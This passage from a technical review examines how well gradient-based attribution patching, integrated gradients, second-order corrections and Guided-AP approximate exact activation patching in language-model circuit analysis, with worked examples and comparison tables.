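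Zhang and Wang's much larger set of measurements doesn't clearly provide the missing evidence, because they use the labels "clean" and "corrupted" inconsistently. In their introduction, they linearize at the corrupted run, but their notation table defines *a* as the clean activation and a + δ as its value after patching. An informal argument in their appendix about adding up errors across layers also takes the second derivatives at the clean activations.

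Zhang and Wang's equations hold from either starting point, but a measured error applies only to the intervention that produced it. The notation table implies that their error figures are for noising, while the introduction implies denoising. Their released code should show which run supplied the gradients.

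## Does using both runs, or points between them, help?

When the slope of the metric changes steadily along a path, the estimates from the gradients at its start and end have errors in opposite directions. Averaging them removes most of the error if the gap is small. But for most components, as noted above, the corrupted run is not the end of the path, so averaging the gradients from the two runs, which takes little compute, estimates something other than the effect of noising or denoising.

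### Several gradients on one path

Suppose that one component moves from *a* to *a* + δ while the rest of the input stays fixed. Let g(t) = ∇M(a + tδ) · δ be the slope after a fraction *t* of the path, so that the true effect Δ is the average of g(t). Near the start,

g(t) ≈ g(0) + Qt + ½Tt²,

where Q = δᵀHδ is the initial rate of change of the slope and *T* is the rate at which that rate changes. *Q* grows with the square of the gap and *T* with its cube. Averaging over *t* gives Δ ≈ g(0) + ½Q + ⅙T, so the estimates have these errors:

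| Gradient | Estimate | Error (true effect minus estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | g(0) | ½Q + ⅙T |
| End | g(0) + Q + ½T | −½Q − ⅓T |
| Average of start and end | g(0) + ½Q + ¼T | −T/12 |
| Midpoint | g(0) + ½Q + ⅛T | +T/24 |

A single endpoint's gradient leaves a second-order error of ½*Q*. The errors at the two endpoints have opposite signs, so averaging the estimates cancels them and leaves only a third-order error. The midpoint gradient also leaves only a third-order error, because the slope halfway along already includes half of the change *Q*. This error is half as large as the average's and has the opposite sign. Simpson's rule gives the midpoint estimate twice the weight of the average, so it cancels the third-order term *T* too.

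If the curvature changes at a rate of at most L₃, the error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/12 for the average of the two runs' gradients and L₃‖δ‖³/24 for the gradient at the midpoint. Splitting the path into *m* equal segments and taking the gradient in the middle of each lowers the second bound to L₃‖δ‖³/(24m²).

The sigmoid shows how much this helps over a short gap and a long one:

| Gradient | Move from 1 to 2 | Move from 1 to 5 |
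|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.197 | 0.786 |
| End | 0.105 | 0.027 |
| Average of start and end | 0.151 | 0.407 |
| Midpoint | 0.149 | 0.181 |
| Simpson's rule | 0.150 | 0.256 |
| Five midpoints | 0.150 | 0.260 |
| True change | 0.150 | 0.262 |

Over the short gap, either the average of the two runs' gradients or the gradient at the midpoint is enough. Over the long gap, the average gives an estimate 55% too high and the midpoint gives one 31% too low, while using five midpoints gives an estimate within 1% of the true change.

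Averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs misses nearly all of the change if both runs lie on plateaus. On the steep sigmoid from the earlier plateau example, the true change is 0.987, but the average gives 0.066, the same as either run alone. Using the gradient at the midpoint gives 2.5, while averaging the gradients at the midpoints of five equal intervals between the runs gives 0.991.

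None of this saves compute for a single component, though, because each extra gradient requires a forward and a backward pass, while one forward pass with the full replacement gives the exact effect.

### Averaging the clean and corrupted runs

The affordable version takes one gradient on each real run and uses both for every component:

(corrupted activation − clean activation) · ½(gradient on the clean run + gradient on the corrupted run).

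This adds one backward pass to ordinary attribution patching, which raises the cost from about four forward passes to about six.

The formula is half the noising estimate minus half the denoising estimate, so it estimates the mean of the noising effect and the sign-reversed denoising effect. If *H* and *H*′ are the component's second derivatives on the clean and corrupted runs, the leading error relative to that mean is ¼δᵀ(H − H′)δ. The curvature errors cancel to the extent that the two runs have the same curvature along the gap.

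The mean can still be far from either effect. In the two toy circuits with metrics *xy* and *x + y − xy*, both inputs fall from 1 to 0. The gradient for each input is 1 on one run and 0 on the other, so the average is ½ and each input gets a score of −½, half of the total change of −1. But the noising effect of *x* is −1 in the first circuit, where the output needs both inputs, and 0 in the second, where *y* can substitute for *x*. Averaging gives *x* the same score in both cases.

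That may suit a researcher who wants a shortlist of components that matter in either direction, because a zero gradient on one run no longer forces the score to zero. It is a weakness for anyone who wants the noising effect. For components in the same layer, write δᵢ for the gap of component *i* and Hᵢⱼ for the mixed second derivatives with component *j*. To second order, averaging changes the clean run's estimate for component *i* by

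½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

The first term exactly corrects the noising estimate. The second comes from the other components changing at the same time, and the noising effect doesn't include it. In the circuit *xy*, the first term is zero and the second is ½, so averaging turns a correct estimate of −1 into −½. Averaging improves the noising estimate only when the error it adds is smaller than the error it removes.

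### When one component feeds another

For components that don't feed one another, these scores add up to the total difference in the metric between the two runs, up to a third-order error. This doesn't hold for components in successive layers. Suppose one component passes its value unchanged to a second, whose output is the metric. The value is 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. Noising either component lowers the metric by 1, so the two exact effects add up to −2, although the metric falls by only 1 between the runs. The sum counts the same drop twice because corrupting the first component also changes the second.

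This also makes it harder to move all activations gradually from clean to corrupted. Hanna and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. Marks and colleagues, who developed a method for circuits of sparse features, blend the outputs of one sublayer at a time. AutoCircuit, a software package by Miller and colleagues, blends every component's current output with its corrupted output in a single pass.

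The single pass is faster, but the blends compound from one component to the next. Suppose each component in a chain copies its input, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A halfway blend sets the first output to ½. The second component receives ½ and blends it with 0, which gives ¼, and the third gives ⅛. Later components therefore end up much closer to their corrupted values than intended.

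### Three forms of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to explain the influence of a network's inputs, averages gradients at several points between a baseline and the actual input. For attribution patching, the method has three forms, which differ in what moves along the path:

| Form | What moves | Cost with *m* steps |
|---|---|---|
| One component's own path | That component, with the others responding only to it | *m* forward and backward passes per component |
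| All activations together | Every component's output, usually one sublayer at a time | About *m* forward and backward passes per layer |
| Input embeddings | The vectors for the input words, with the whole model responding | *m* forward and backward passes in total |

Only the first form is certain to approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows, but it also takes the most compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching would take 1,024 forward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, integrated gradients with ten steps takes about 30 times as much compute as exact patching. Unlike exact patching, it breaks the effect down over the individual numbers in the activation.

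Zhang and Wang used this form as a reference for accuracy in smaller models. The table gives the error on the five heads with the largest effects.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | Ten steps on each head's own path |
|---|---|---|
| Name task, GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Name task, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Name task, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Name task, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 17.3% |
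| Greater-Than, Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 24.6% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 33.0% |
| Factual completion, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| Factual completion, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Factual completion, Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 63.9% |

The errors fall in every row, but many remain large for a method that should converge to the exact effect. On the name task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Very abrupt jumps along the path could slow convergence. Or the gradients and the exact measurements may have used slightly different interventions, which would leave an error that more steps could not remove. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

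The third form is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced. It scores the edge from component *u* to component *v* in four steps:

1. Record the output of *u* on the clean and corrupted runs, and subtract to get its gap.
2. Blend the clean and corrupted word embeddings in *m* proportions, and run the model on each blend.
3. On each run, compute the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of *v*.
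4. Average these gradients and multiply the average by the gap.

Zhang and Wang also use the name EAP-IG for the form that moves all activations directly. This form and the one that moves the embeddings can give different scores, because a component's activation may not move in a straight line or at a steady rate when the embeddings do. Suppose the input moves from 0 to 1, the component's activation is the square of the input, and the metric is the square of the activation. Replacing the activation changes the metric by 1. As the number of steps grows, the component's average gradient approaches ⅔ if the inputs are evenly spaced, and the correct value of 1 if the activations are.

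The placement of the points matters too. Hanna and colleagues space them evenly between the corrupted and clean inputs, including the clean run but not the corrupted one. On a single path, this leaves a second-order error of ½Q/m. For the sigmoid with a clean value at 1 and a corrupted value at 5, their spacing gives 0.343 with five points, while five midpoints give 0.260. The true change is 0.262. With two points, their spacing gives 0.484, which is worse than averaging the two ends.

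This may explain one of Hanna and colleagues' results. In tests with between 2 and 50 steps, two steps produced an unfaithful circuit for the Greater-Than task, while three or more gave similar, good results. Two steps also did worse than averaging the clean and corrupted gradients. They chose five steps to leave a margin. In theory, that makes EAP-IG five times slower than ordinary edge attribution patching. Zhang and Wang found it about three times slower for GPT-2 small on 100 examples, taking 4.9 seconds instead of 1.6.

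### Better circuits without better estimates

Hanna and colleagues judged the scores by testing the circuits built from them. They ran the model with clean activations on the circuit's edges and corrupted activations on all other edges. A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as it does on the clean prompt. They scaled faithfulness so that 0 is the corrupted result and 1 is the clean result. They compared plain edge attribution patching, EAP-IG and exact patching in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges.

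EAP-IG's gains over the plain method varied across six tasks. It raised faithfulness by about 0.1 on Greater-Than with small circuits, and by at least 0.2 when the model had to name a capital city's country. The gap was widest on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". The plain method's circuits there were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because its scores missed an essential edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer. On the name task, circuits from both gradient methods leveled off at about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

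The researchers then compared each edge's score with its exact noising effect. EAP-IG did not consistently have a lower error than the plain method, and the difference between the two was tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects, at above 0.8 on every task. But its ranking of all the edges was further from the exact ranking than the plain method's, and was generally closer only among roughly the top 50 edges.

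These results are compatible. A correlation depends heavily on the few edges with large effects and is unaffected by errors in overall scale, while a ranking of all edges depends mostly on the thousands with little effect. Finding a circuit depends on placing the right edges near the top, so a method can improve circuits without estimating the typical edge more accurately. The lack of improvement in accuracy is also consistent with EAP-IG removing a component's own curvature error but adding effects from other components that change at the same time.

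Averaging only the clean and corrupted gradients did nearly as well as EAP-IG with five steps, which was better only on subject–verb agreement. The slower method that blends activations gave about the same results as EAP-IG. AutoCircuit's single-pass version did worse on every task except the name task.

Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) adopted the two-run average for this reason in *SAGE*, a framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders. They used it to find where a model represents particular attributes of a prompt, and present it as an approximation to the noising effect. Hanna and colleagues' comparison supports using the average to find important edges in similar prompt pairs. It doesn't show that the average approximates noising, because they measured only whether whole circuits preserve the behavior.

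The advantage of interpolation looks less consistent in the larger comparison in *MIB*. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and takes the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower numbers are better. Both interpolated methods used five steps.

| Task and model | Plain | Blended inputs | Blended activations | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
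| Name task, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Name task, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Name task, Gemma-2-2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |
| Name task, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | – |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | – |
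| Easy science questions, Gemma-2-2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | – |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | – |

Blending the inputs scored lower than the plain method in four rows, the same in four and higher in three. Its average over the table is 0.068, against 0.075 for the plain method, but the plain method has the lower average if the Qwen name task is excluded. *MIB*'s conclusion that blended inputs work best on average is also based on a second measure, which rewards circuits only for components that help performance.

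The plain method's scores depended more on the replacement activation. On the name task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with activations from the paired prompt scored 0.03, compared with 0.29 for mean activations and 0.30 for optimized constants. In Qwen, the three scores were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16. The benchmark tests every circuit with activations from the paired prompt, which favors circuits found in the same way. It also doesn't combine interpolation with means or constants, so it can't show whether extra gradient points help more when the replacement is further from the original activation.

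The exact patching column is the clearest evidence that a better circuit doesn't imply better estimates for single components. Exact patching has no estimation error, yet it gave by far the worst circuits of the four methods in Qwen. *MIB* offers two explanations: exact patching is slow, which limited the number of examples, and effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of changing many edges together.

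A separate test used a model trained to contain a known circuit. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a real circuit edge above an edge outside the circuit, so 0.5 means guessing. Blended activations scored 0.81, the plain method 0.73, blended inputs 0.71 and exact patching 0.28. Too few examples should have pushed exact patching towards 0.5, but it scored well below that, so the second explanation probably matters more there. Mean activations (0.78) also did slightly better than activations from the paired prompt (0.73) on this test, which doesn't depend on any replacement at evaluation time.

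### Stability across prompts

More points on a path reduce the approximation error for one prompt pair, but they do not reduce differences between pairs. *Mechanistic interpretability as statistical estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2026) analyzes the variance of EAP-IG and, according to Zhang and Wang, documents instability when the prompts or the method's settings change.

Circuits look more stable across prompts when their components are larger. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used EAP-IG to select the top 10% of components separately for each of 1,000 prompts per task. When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of the components in each prompt's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts. For individual MLP neurons, the figure was 3.9%.

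High recurrence doesn't show that the scores are accurate. The study also ran relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. On the same examples, the two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Much of what recurs under EAP-IG, especially MLP blocks, is therefore common to many tasks, and another attribution method would select a rather different set.

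Researchers can also exploit instability. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) report that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked well in a competition based on *MIB*.

### Are the intermediate points real model states?

A blend of two word embeddings usually doesn't match any word, so EAP-IG takes most of its gradients on inputs that the model never receives in normal use. Whether that matters depends on the path the method follows.

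When only one component's activation is interpolated between the two runs, unnatural intermediate values don't bias the result. The slopes along the path add up to the change in the metric from start to end, so a strange rise partway is canceled by a later fall, as long as there are enough points to capture both. The endpoint may still be off-distribution, but exact patching has the same problem.

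When several components change together, the total still cancels in this way, but the individual scores may not. Consider the metric *x* + 3*x*(1 − *x*)*y*, where both inputs are 0 in one run and 1 in the other. The second term is zero when *x* is 0 or 1, so in either run, switching *x* alone changes the metric by 1 and switching *y* alone has no effect. On the straight path between the runs, however, *x* takes intermediate values at which *y* does affect the metric, and integrated gradients gives *x* and *y* a score of ½ each.

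Taking gradients only on the two real runs avoids unnatural points, so it correctly gives *y* a score of zero here. But the curvature error remains. *x* gets a score of −½ because the slopes in the two runs, 1 and −2, are averaged.

In Hanna and colleagues' comparison, the two-run average matched EAP-IG on five of six tasks, so blended inputs are mostly unnecessary for finding faithful circuits in GPT-2 small. There is also no sign that they do much harm, but this evidence is indirect because the comparison doesn't test whether blended inputs distort the scores of particular components.

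*EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path with one meant to avoid saturated regions. Zhang and Wang credit it with more faithful circuits. For one component, the shape of the path cannot change the exact total, only the number of points needed to approximate it. For several components, it also changes how the total is divided among them. In the circuit *xy*, lowering *x* to 0 before *y* attributes the whole change of −1 to *x*, and lowering *y* first attributes it all to *y*. The straight path attributes half to each. A curved path can therefore improve a circuit by dividing the total differently, without estimating any single patch more accurately.

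*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops the corrupted run from the scoring. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations. It averages these gradients over paraphrases of each prompt and finds directions that recur across prompts, separately for the attention and MLP weights of each layer. A head or MLP matrix gets a high score if its layer's gradients point in consistent directions and it contributes a large share of them for its size.

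This removes both the activation gap and the blended inputs, since every gradient comes from a real prompt. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the paper reports circuits comparable to or better than those from the EAP family, and the ten top-ranked heads on the name task in GPT-2 small all belonged to the known circuit. Its evaluation of the circuits still used corrupted activations. A component whose gradient is near zero on every paraphrase would still get a low score, so saturation remains a risk. Because the method specifies no replacement activation, its scores don't estimate the effect of any particular patch.

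## How can the error be detected and corrected?

A researcher can reduce the error of attribution patching by computing the curvature that the gradient leaves out, or by patching some components exactly. For a single component, the curvature correction takes more compute than the exact patch. The correction saves compute only if one calculation covers many components, but then it no longer estimates the effect of patching each one alone.

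### The second-order correction

Over a short gap, most of the error is the quadratic term ½δᵀHδ. Zhang and Wang compute this term and add it to the estimate:

1. Compute the gradient g = ∇M(a), and have the software keep its record of the calculation so that it can differentiate *g* as well.
2. Multiply *g* by δ, which gives the ordinary estimate. Differentiate this number with respect to *a* while holding δ fixed. The result is the Hessian-vector product Hδ.
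3. Multiply Hδ by δ, halve the result and add it to the estimate, which becomes g · δ + ½δᵀHδ.

Suppose the activation has two entries, the metric is x² + xy, and the patch moves the activation from (1, 2) to (0, 1). Then δ is (−1, −1), the gradient (2x + y, x) is (4, 1), and the ordinary estimate is −5. As a function of x and y, g · δ is −3x − y. Its gradient, Hδ, is (−3, −1), so δᵀHδ is 4. Adding half of 4 to the ordinary estimate gives −3, which is the exact change because the metric is quadratic.

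For a real model, the remainder Φ is still missing. Its bound grows with the cube of the gap, so over a long gap the corrected estimate can be worse than the original. The multi-step version therefore divides the gap into *K* equal steps and applies the correction afresh at the start of each. Step *k* starts at aₖ = a + (k/K)δ, with *k* running from 0 to K − 1, and the estimate is

Σₖ [∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ / (2K²)].

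Each step covers 1/*K* of the gap, so the bound on its remainder is *K*³ times smaller. The *K* remainders add up to at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6*K*²), so using five steps lowers the bound by a factor of 25.

The table shows the effect on a sigmoid when the activation moves from 1 to 9.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1.573 |
| One second-order step | −1.335 |
| Two steps | 0.034 |
| Five steps | 0.237 |
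| Ten steps | 0.260 |
| True change | 0.269 |

The sigmoid bends downward at 1. The one-step formula applies that bend across all eight units, although the real curve levels off about halfway. The resulting estimate has the wrong sign and a larger error than the estimate from the gradient alone.

### Results on the most important heads

In their main comparison, Zhang and Wang cover the five heads with the largest true effects and express errors as a percentage of the range of true effects.

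| Task and model | Gradient only | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, GPT-2 small | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Name task, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Name task, Gemma-2-2B | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% |
| Name task, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Name task, Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
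| Factual completion, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% |
| Factual completion, Gemma-2-2B | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Factual completion, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Factual completion, Gemma-2-9B | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
| Factual completion, Pythia-410M | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

On the name task, five steps removed most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M, but on factual completion they removed only 6 to 23% of it. Integrated gradients did no better on the factual tasks. In the three models where Zhang and Wang ran both methods, the two errors differed by at most half a percentage point. Two different formulas would probably not reach the same wrong value unless both had nearly converged. The remaining error may therefore come from the causes suggested earlier for integrated gradients, either abrupt jumps or a mismatch between the gradients and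 the exact measurements.

The largest relative improvement was on Greater-Than in Gemma-2-2B, where one step lowered the error from 7.41% to 0.62%. This result should be treated with caution because, according to a note to the same results, the task is incompatible with Gemma, which splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens.

For typical components rather than the top five heads, one step lowered the relative error by 72 to 90% for attention heads and by 56 to 67% for neurons measured before their activation function, but by only 2 to 7% for neurons measured after it. Second-order curvature in the later layers therefore explains little of the 4 to 6% error that remains for neurons measured after activation.

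The correction can also help find a component that attribution patching missed. On the name task, it moved head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 from 27th to 12th in the ranking, so a researcher who exactly patched the top 20 would now find it. The head's estimated effect increased to 0.404, still only about half of the true effect.

### Why one step failed on Pythia-410M

Zhang and Wang attribute the jump from 22.34% to 47.48% to gaps too large for a single expansion, as in the sigmoid example. The multi-step results support this, since three or more steps removed the failure and the gains became small after five to ten. Adding a third-order term at the starting point didn't help, which is expected if the problem is using derivatives far from where they apply.

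Overshoot doesn't explain the whole error, since 18% remains after five steps. The damage seems to affect only a few heads. On the same task, one step lowered the median error by 50% with zero ablation and by 36% with resampling. The ranking of all 384 heads hardly changed, but the quality of the top five fell sharply. A researcher who looked only at the median would have concluded that the correction worked.

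### Comparison with integrated gradients at equal cost

Each second-order step needs two backward passes, so five steps need ten, the same as integrated gradients with ten points. With ten passes each, Zhang and Wang report that the second-order method tied on seven of nine tasks and won narrowly on two, with 2.97% against 3.30% for GPT-2 on the name task and 2.94% against 3.16% for Qwen.

They also claim better accuracy than integrated gradients at 3.5 times less compute on the Pythia name task, based on comparing five second-order steps (18.03%) with 35 gradient points. But integrated gradients did better with ten points (17.3%) than with 35, and at least as well as the five second-order steps.

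Some of the published comparisons are inconsistent. For GPT-2 on Greater-Than, the errors are 23.33% and 32.98%, but the paired test gives a difference of 0.16 percentage points, and the result is reported as a tie.

On a smooth path, plain gradients have a smaller theoretical error bound than second-order steps for the same number of backward passes. With ten passes, the bound is L₃‖δ‖³/2,400 for gradients at ten midpoints and L₃‖δ‖³/150 for five second-order steps. When a sigmoid's input moves from 1 to 9, the true change in output is 0.269. Ten midpoints give 0.266, and five second-order steps give 0.237. The spacing of the points may matter more than the choice between the two methods.

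### The reliability score

The reliability score is the size of the second-order correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|).

A score of 0.1 means the correction would change the estimate by a tenth, and a score of 1 means it would double the estimate or cancel it. If Δ̂ is zero, Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite, so the component always counts as unreliable.

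Computing the score takes as much work as computing the correction, because both need δᵀHδ. Zhang and Wang propose scoring every component and correcting only those above a threshold. They report that a threshold of 0.1 gives 97% of the full benefit with 28% of the compute. But once a researcher has the scores, the one-step corrections need only an addition, so selecting components can save compute only on further steps or exact patches.

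The score also misses some bad estimates because it uses curvature only at the starting point. For a move from 0 to −6 on the sigmoid, the estimate is three times too large, but the score is zero because the curvature at 0 is zero. The score can miss errors from crossing a ReLU's kink for the same reason.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error exceeded 50%. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the bad estimates, but it selected 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had bad estimates. About 16% of all components therefore had bad estimates, so a selected component was a little over twice as likely to have one as a random component.

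The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.70, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If the score ordered components at random on each side of the 0.3 threshold, the threshold figures would give an AUC of about 0.79. Since the actual AUC is lower, bad estimates must tend to have lower scores than good ones among components above the threshold. The score therefore seems more useful as a yes-or-no flag than as a ranking.

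Zhang and Wang also divided components into quarters by the length of the gap and by the size of the true effect. In the upper three quarters, the AUC was above 0.97 for every model. This is consistent with an overall AUC of 0.70 if most bad estimates are in the lowest quarter and the score works poorly there. For example, the overall AUC would be 0.70 if 75% of the bad estimates were in the lowest quarter and each had a 61% chance of scoring higher than a good one, while the rest had a 97% chance.

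That pattern is plausible, since a tiny effect can easily have a large relative error. But the published figures don't confirm it, because they don't give the number of bad estimates in each group. A researcher can sort components by gap length in advance, but sorting them by true effect requires running the exact patches that the score is meant to replace.

The share of components above 0.3 is also uncertain. In a separate test on Pythia-410M, it was 7.0% rather than 40%. A different mix of heads and neurons could explain the difference, but a value of 0.3 still can't be interpreted the same way across analyses.

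### Can one pass correct every component?

One backward pass gives the ordinary gradient for every component, but a single Hessian-vector product does not isolate each component's second-order correction. Let δ now stand for the gaps of all components together. One additional backward pass gives the joint product Hδ, whose entries for component *i* are the sum of Hᵢⱼδⱼ over every *j*. Taking the dot product of these entries with ½δᵢ gives the correction for patching component *i* alone, ½δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ, plus half of each interaction term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ with *j* ≠ *i*. The interaction terms are an error here because the other components stay unchanged when only *i* is patched. For components in the same layer, averaging the clean and corrupted gradients gives the same adjustment to second order, including the unwanted interactions, without needing second derivatives. To exclude the interactions, the researcher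 has to set every other gap to zero and compute a separate product for each component.

Zhang and Wang are inconsistent about which version they use. They use isolated terms in their error guarantee for the whole workflow, and what they call exact isolated-edge scores in their circuit benchmark. But in an appendix on implementation, they take the corrections for individual components from the joint product.

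The accuracy figures suggest isolated products, because five steps came within about 3% of the exact single-head effects in several models, but the running times suggest joint products. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten-point integrated gradients would take 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B. By their count, one second-order step needs a fifth as many backward passes, or about 120 GPU-hours, yet they report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. They also ran five steps on Llama, which by the same count needs as many backward passes as the integrated gradients they call infeasible. Their released code should show which product was used for each result. Until someone checks it, the claim that one extra backward pass corrects every component individually isn't established.

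In their later paper, Zhang and colleagues compared each head's interactions with its own curvature term on the name task in Qwen3-8B. The combined size of the interactions (the square root of the sum of their squares) was a median of 5.8 times as large as the curvature term among 32 heads, and 77 times as large among all 1,152.

Randomly flipping the signs of the gaps cancels the interactions on average, because each is equally likely to be added or subtracted. Averaging over *R* products with random signs reduces the noise by a factor of √R. For a typical head, the noise in one product is 77 times the size of the term being estimated, so reducing it to the size of that term would take about 6,000 products, which is far more compute than patching all 1,152 heads exactly.

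### Correcting known sources of error

Kramár and colleagues avoid second derivatives in AtP*, their improved version of attribution patching, by treating two common failures separately.

The first fix recomputes the attention softmax exactly. For each query or key, it calculates the attention weights that the patch would produce, subtracts the clean weights and multiplies the difference by the gradient at the weights. In the earlier saturation example, noising a key lowers an attention weight by 0.724, while a linear estimate from the gradient at the key gives a fall of 0.040. The fix uses the full 0.724 and approximates only the effect of the later layers linearly. Applying it to all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, it gave most of the improvement for attention components.

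Measuring a neuron after its activation function works the same way. Zhang and Wang criticize earlier fixes as only local, but their evidence that *f*″(*z*) is a poor correction doesn't apply to an exactly recomputed softmax. They left AtP* out of their main comparison because it works on different components.

The second failure is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.01. To disrupt the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It takes one extra backward pass per layer. The averaged score helps find components but does not estimate the net effect more accurately.

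### Checking by exact patching

One exact patch needs one forward pass, while an isolated second-order correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes. In a test on Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.009 seconds per exact patch and 0.13 seconds per Hessian-vector product, so one product took as long as about 15 exact patches. They ran the patches in batches and the products one by one, so part of the difference comes from the implementation. Even with equal batching, the exact patch takes less compute and has no approximation error.

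The simplest correction is to replace the largest estimates with exact measurements. To look for important components among those with smaller estimates, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of them together and use the results to bound the probability that a large effect is still missing. This tests many components in one forward pass, although effects within a subset can interact or cancel.

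### Guided-AP

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues presented in an October 2026 preprint, uses exact patches on some components to correct the estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, it allows 256 exact patches per layer. The first 64 go to a sample of components spread evenly across large and small estimates. Guided-AP uses the median error in this sample to correct the estimate for every unmeasured component, and the remaining 192 patches go to the components with the largest estimates.

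This correction works when many errors share a sign. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP lowered the mean absolute error by 17% on the name task, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement, compared with a baseline that spent the same running time patching the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings.

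The table compares methods on the name task, using 30 prompts and three layers of 14,336 neurons each. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One second-order step for 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five second-order steps for 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
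| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patches of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Patching every neuron exactly was faster than applying five second-order steps to 256 of them.

Guided-AP's gain comes mostly from thousands of neurons with small effects. Adding the same number to all their estimates doesn't single out an important neuron whose estimate is unusually low. Both Guided-AP and the baseline found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

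Rounding may also contribute to the shared error. Every exact effect on a prompt is calculated by subtracting the same clean-run metric, so a rounding error in that metric shifts all the effects together. When the researchers rescored the main name-task results against a more precise final calculation, the gain fell from 17% to 10%. Using the same precision for the exact patches raised it back to 16%.

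Guided-AP also has a version for many prompts, which learns each head's average error from 1,600 exact patches on 50 earlier prompts. On factual completion, this lowered the error of average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with uncorrected attribution patching. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. The calibration patches go to heads with large estimates, and a head's errors on the prompts where it is patched may differ from its errors on others. Where the correction helps, it takes roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the compute used in calibration. For 100 prompts, using the same compute for ordinary exact patches was better in every setting.

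Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang co-wrote both the second-order paper and the Guided-AP preprint, so the two sets of measurements aren't independent. The later paper lists the earlier one as a NeurIPS publication. Kramár and colleagues' paper is also a preprint, and Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, is one of its authors.

### A worked order of checks for one prompt pair

For the John and Mary prompts in GPT-2 small, a researcher who wants the noising effects on the logit difference could proceed as follows:

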